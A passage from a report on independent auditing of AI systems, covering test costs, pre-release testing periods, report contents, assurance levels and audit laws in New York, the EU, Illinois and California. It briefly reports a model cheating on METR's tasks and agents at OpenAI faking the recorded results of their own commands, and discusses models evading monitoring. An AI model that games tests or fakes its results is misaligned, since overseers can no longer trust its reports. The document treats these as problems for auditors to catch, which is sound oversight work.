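A fairness test of the loan assistant can be much cheaper, because software can count the recommendations. Suppose the bank's auditor makes 5,400 calls, as Facchini did for each model and pitch. If each call contains 1,500 words of instructions and loan file, and each answer is 150 words, then each call uses about 2,200 tokens, at roughly four tokens for every three words.

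Providers list separate prices for input and output tokens and change them often, so a real budget should use the listed prices on the day. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tests used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $16 per million on average. At that price, the fairness test costs

$$5{,}400 \times 2{,}200 \times \frac{\$16}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$190$$

That average is from 2025 and covers nine models. But even at five times the price, the test would cost less than $1,000, far less than the expert grading.

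Agents cost more to test than single calls because they take many steps to finish a task and process more text at each step. In the same 2025 tests, agent runs cost an average of $1.84 each, so 5,400 would cost about $9,900. The difference matters most for rare failures, because bounding a failure rate at 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials, which would cost about $10,600 as single calls but $552,000 as agent runs.

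Standard benchmarks cost less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800, so running them five times to measure how much the results vary would cost about $4,000.

Testing a system on long tasks can cost far more than testing it on short ones. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task. At $16 per million tokens, an attempt that used all of them would cost $512. One such attempt at each of the 170 tasks would cost about $87,000, and ten attempts at each would cost about $870,000. These are upper limits, since an agent may finish early.

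METR found that using more than five million tokens per attempt helped only modestly. A five-million-token limit would reduce the maximum cost of attempting each task once to $13,600, but could slightly understate the model's ability.

### When the audit outlasts the model

An audit can take longer than a model stays available. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and the Upstart audit took more than three years.

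A four-week audit started on release day would have ended about a week after Google released the successor on September 2. The bank could have relied on the result for only four weeks before a different model began answering its requests. At a price of $40,000, the audit would have cost $10,000 per week of use.

Some models stay available much longer. The dated version of GPT-4.1 will have been available for 21 months when OpenAI shuts it down. A four-week audit makes more sense for such a model, although version drift can still shorten the audit's useful life. Before paying for a long audit, the bank should ask the provider how long it will keep the model available.

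### How long testers get before release

Testing before release avoids losing part of the model's life to the audit, but providers usually allow little time for it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that companies and testers have disclosed, using an AI model for the research and checking some entries by hand:

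| Model and release date | Tester | Testing period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
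| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Only the GPT-5 test came close to the code's standard, because METR first got access four weeks before release. Many companies disclose no testing period, so the tests in the table may not be typical.

Sometimes a tester gets no time before release. In September 2026, AISI was left out of the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Governments can also affect access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) repeats a *Telegraph* report that the Trump administration asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release, then withdrew the request in October.

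Short deadlines can prevent an assessment, and Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received one version of the model on January 24, 2026, and another two days later, for a release on February 5. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

In its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR did not assess the model's alignment or the risk of misuse. It also chose not to assess whether the model might sabotage work inside OpenAI, because a convincing answer might need much closer cooperation with the company. METR tried other software for running the agent but could not complete a fully fair comparison in time.

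Giving auditors more time doesn't solve every problem. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. A longer test might have let METR repair the tasks and try again. But METR also argued that no traditional pre-release test can show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

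Charnock and colleagues note that longer tests also take up company employees' time and can interfere with release schedules. However, they expect longer tests to reduce false alarms, because testers can repeat a surprising result before reporting it. This could keep a provider from delaying a release over a danger that doesn't exist.

### Ways to save time

Automated auditors can read far more than people can, but METR and Redwood found that the AI agents they used at OpenAI had much worse judgement than human researchers. An automated search found 96 transcripts with clear evidence that some of the agents under investigation had faked the recorded results of their own commands. The search saved weeks of reading but missed several other cases, including one involving the agent that had started the main message board. People also found the automated work hard to check, because the transcripts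 and the auditing agents' analysis of them were often difficult to interpret.

Reusable tests spread the cost of writing tasks and checking answers over many audits. METR uses many of the same tasks for each new model and already has estimates of how long people take to do them. But old tests can contain faults that distort every result. When METR removed seven faulty tasks, its estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

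Auditors can also run only a benchmark's most informative tasks, chosen by how earlier agents performed on them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* warns that the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has data on only 13 to 38 agents per benchmark, which limits how reliably auditors can choose those tasks. A smaller set of tasks may also miss failures that matter to the bank.

Early access lets auditors find problems while the provider can still fix them, but they may test a different model from the one customers get. For example, METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5. Auditors should repeat a sample of the tests on the final version, and the provider needs to leave enough time for this.

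Retesting only what has changed saves the most work when updates are small. METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly by treating it as an improvement on GPT-5, which it had already assessed. It relied on several assurances from OpenAI that it did not independently verify, including that training had not encouraged the model to hide relevant information. If such an assurance is wrong, the auditor may skip the test that would have found the problem.

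Small changes can also add up. If five updates each raise the loan assistant's failure rate by one percentage point, the rate rises from 4% to 9%, though each increase may look harmless on its own. The auditor should therefore compare each new version with the version originally audited as well as with the previous one.

### Who can do the work, and who pays them

Auditors need technical skill and an understanding of how organisations work, and Kahn reports that AI companies often hire away the few people who have both. Brundage proposes building teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, safety nonprofits and universities. This would make the skills easier to find, but people from different fields would need time to agree on methods.

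New York City's hiring law created demand for auditors before anyone had agreed on their qualifications. Groves and colleagues found that auditors variously based their claims to competence on social statistics, software engineering, human resources or occupational psychology, and disagreed about whether an auditor should also advise the client. Even so, three firms produced more than half of the published audits, according to Bias Audit USA, which credits the figure to Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*.

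Safety testing also depends on a few organisations. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine evaluation reports from 2025 and two from 2026, when METR also carried out two broader risk assessments. A small organisation that does deeper reviews may have to test fewer models.

Some auditors in New York also sell consulting to the companies they audit. Interviewees told Groves and colleagues that consulting paid more than the audit, which might bring in only one fee a year. An auditor who hopes to sell consulting later may hesitate to publish a damaging result.

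Donations avoid this problem but are less predictable. When AVERI launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal. Its donors included the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, a specialist AI insurer called the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. If AI companies stopped providing free use of their models, donations would have to cover that too. For one review like METR's at OpenAI, model use alone would cost more than 5% of what AVERI had raised.

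Brundage expects insurers, investors and large customers to create more demand for audits. An insurer would have a strong reason to want accurate results, because it would have to pay for losses caused by systems it insured. It would have less reason to publish those results, since competitors could use them to price their own policies.

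## Reporting the result and the laws that govern auditors

Most people who rely on an audit see only the report or a summary of it, so they have to judge how much to trust the result without seeing the evidence.

### What a report must contain

Suppose the auditor of the bank's loan assistant has finished a correspondence experiment and wants to report that "the model is unbiased". No test could support that claim, because it covers every use, every group and every definition of bias. The experiment could support this one:

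> In tests from April 6 to April 17, the bank's loan assistant recommended approval 0.4 percentage points less often when an application had a name common among Black Americans than when the same application had a name common among white Americans (95% confidence interval: 1.5 points less often to 0.7 points more often). We drew 3,000 applications at random from those the bank received in March and used a different pair of names for each.

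The interval comes from the pairs in which the two versions got different recommendations. If 150 of these favoured the white name and 138 the Black name, the gap is 12 in 3,000, or 0.4 points, and the margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{150 + 138}}{3{,}000} \approx 1.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the auditor and the bank had agreed in advance to accept a gap of up to 2 points, the assistant would pass, because the whole interval is within that limit. With only 300 applications and the same proportions, the interval would run from 3.9 points less often to 3.1 points more often. The auditor could still truthfully report "no statistically significant gap", but the true gap might be nearly twice the limit.

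Readers also need to know how the auditor got the result and where it stops applying:

| What the report should include | Example for the loan assistant |
|---|---|
| System and date | Identifier, version named in the replies, the bank's instructions and settings, dates of testing |
| Access | Black-box access to a test copy; the auditor confirmed that its settings matched the live system |
| Test distribution | Personal loan applications received in March |
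| Uncertainty | The confidence interval, and the grader's error rates if a person or model graded the answers |
| Omissions | No tests for sex or age, or for bias caused by other information in the file |
| Redactions | The bank removed the text of its instructions; no conclusion depends on it |
| Payment | The bank paid a fixed fee, agreed before testing |
| What would void the result | A different model, new instructions or tools, or the passing of 12 months |

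If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. They would let the company correct factual errors in a draft, but would record its objections so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. The company's board would get the full report, while the public might get only a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

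### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard checklist for this kind of information. An audit card covers six topics: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For each topic, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The card can be a separate document or part of a longer report.

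To see what auditors already disclose, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside testers. Every report described the testing procedure at least briefly, but much of the context was missing:

| Information | Reports that included it (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Access, computing power or time available | 7 |
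| Selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 |
| Conditions that would make the result out of date | 0 |

Even the three reports that covered selection or contracts mostly described people hired to attempt the same tasks as the model, rather than the evaluators.

The survey used a simple three-point scale that measured disclosure rather than quality. A report would have received full marks for review if its writers disclosed that nobody had reviewed it and explained why. Practice has probably improved since the survey, at least among the best auditors. For example, METR's 2026 reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed payment, access and redactions.

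A card takes time to fill in, which burdens small auditors, and readers usually can't check whether the answers are true. Its main benefit is that it makes omissions obvious. A reader of a long report may not notice that it leaves out who paid, but would notice a blank space beside "payment".

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop frontier AI. A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not a safer company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

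| Level | Duration and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, with and without filters, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
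| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; gray-box access, extensive documents and interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years; white-box access to every model and authority to examine anything | The company has had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
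| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

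AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically feasible. One obstacle is that nobody can yet reliably account for all of a company's computing power, which auditors would have to do to rule out a secret training run. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

A single grade can hide important differences between audits. METR's review of Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length, internal data and interviews, but it covered only the pace of AI research. The six-day review at OpenAI was short even for AAL-1, yet the team read internal messages that an AAL-1 auditor would not normally see. Auditors should therefore report scope, access and duration alongside any grade. These levels apply to developers, so the bank's auditor can't use them directly, but it can copy the practice of listing what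 the audit would have missed.

### Is financial auditing a good model?

Supporters of AI audits often compare them to financial audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on the accounts they approve, and points to Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. The risk to its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving them. After the scandal, the US created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, which suggests that they don't think reputation is enough either.

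The comparison with financial auditing is weakest on audit criteria. An accountant checks a company's books against detailed rules and can confirm a cash balance with the company's bank. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for an audit. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

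Without agreed criteria, auditors often have to check whether a company followed its own safety policy. This rewards companies for promising little. A company that promises to test for cyber risks once a year can pass easily, while one that promises monthly tests and misses two may fail, even though it did ten times as much testing.

Brundage and colleagues concede that an AAL-1 assessment would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. They include it because it still provides better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. I think that is a good reason to do such assessments, but a report that calls one an audit should state the level prominently, because most readers who see "independently audited" will assume something closer to AAL-3.

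### The law in December 2026

Two sets of rules already apply. Illinois and California have passed laws whose main audit provisions start in 2028 or later.

| Rule | Who is audited | Against what | By whom | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 (in force) | Employers' automated hiring tools | Adverse impact ratios by sex and race, with no pass mark | An independent auditor | A summary of the results |
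| EU code of practice (in force for companies that sign it) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Severe risks, using limits each provider sets | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed to deal with a risk |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The law's safety requirements | An independent auditor with no financial interest in the company | A summary and a redacted report |
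| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2028 and 2029) | Nobody has to have an audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditors | Information about the auditors, not their reports |

New York City requires employers to have a hiring tool audited within the year before they use it, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. But the law doesn't require them to change anything if the ratios are low, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered.

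In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that uses no covered tool has nothing to publish. Enforcement has been weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed how employers behave.

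**European Union.** The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it agree to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified. The companies report to the EU's AI Office, which has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026.

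Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 laws, policies and other governance documents. A draft of the code was one of only two that called for disclosing evaluators' access and resources. But the code wouldn't help the bank's customers much, because it does not require an audit of how a particular lender's assistant treats applicants.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act was the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The annual audit requirement begins a year later, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The California and New York laws on which Illinois based its own have no equivalent requirement.

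According to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send them to a state agency and the attorney general. Private citizens can't sue under the law. The safety policies it requires concern catastrophic risks, so a developer could pass every audit even if its model gave inaccurate or unfair loan advice.

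California's governor signed two laws on September 9, 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". These organisations may charge market rates, but their pay can't depend on their findings. They must report each year on their methods and funding, and explain any redactions.

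The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An uninvited test of a public chatbot probably wouldn't count as such an audit, since it doesn't examine a company's internal controls.

A registered auditor's report must cover the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any gaps in access, and suggest fixes where appropriate. The report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

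The registry law bars auditors from evaluating their own work or seeking a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job there for a year afterwards. The final law dropped that rule, so an auditor can give a company a favourable report and start working there within days.

Virginia has ordered only a study of whether to license auditors. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a federal regulator, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, with legal authority that METR's staff at Anthropic don't have.

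### Should auditors need accreditation?

Anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor, and few customers can tell a good auditor from a bad one. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with a basic tier and specialist qualifications in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. An oversight body could withdraw accreditation from careless auditors, or ask a second auditor to repeat an audit and compare the results.

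Nobody can write a good accreditation exam until experts agree on what a competent auditor should do. Accrediting auditors too early could lock in poor methods and exclude academics and small nonprofits, who do much of the best work. Brundage and colleagues propose letting people without accreditation take limited roles in an audit, which would partly solve this.

California's registry is much weaker than accreditation. Auditors submit a description of their standards and methods, and the state must publish a disclaimer that registration is not an endorsement. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules, and the public can report misconduct. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own standards instead of the law's independence rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. The board has long experience disciplining auditors, but not judging whether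 someone tested an AI system competently.

Even a basic registry can be expensive. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the scheme. If fees from 50 auditors covered the whole cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A firm that charges $1,950 for a hiring audit could not afford that, so the state may have to subsidise the registry to keep small auditors in the market.

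### Who should be liable when an audit is wrong?

An auditor who can't be sued has less reason to be careful, but full liability can far exceed the audit fee. If an auditor charged $40,000 to examine the loan assistant and borrowers later lost $10 million because of the assistant's advice, full liability would be 250 times the fee. Auditors might then refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need auditing. The audited company could also sue them if an honest but critical report hurt its share price.

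Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. They warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor has to compensate people who are harmed. Such protection is reasonable, but a court could apply it only if there were an agreed standard of good practice, and auditing still lacks the criteria for one.

### Should an audit protect the audited company?

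Legal protection gives companies a reason to hire auditors voluntarily. Under an early version of SB 813, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts hearing injury and property damage cases would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its model. Someone harmed by a certified model would have needed enough evidence to rebut that presumption.

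If an audit shielded companies from liability, they might look for the cheapest one that qualified. Brundage and colleagues warn that granting a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a system in a way that even best practices could not plausibly have prevented.

California's final law dropped the presumption and makes an audit that follows one of the state's identified standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The company can show the court the audit as evidence of care, and the injured person can argue that the auditor tested the wrong thing or that the company ignored the findings. This rule is better while auditing methods are immature, because a court can give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one.

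The Upstart agreement protected the company from a lawsuit by the advocacy groups only as long as the company accepted the auditor's recommendations. A legislature that wanted to reward audits could also attach this condition.
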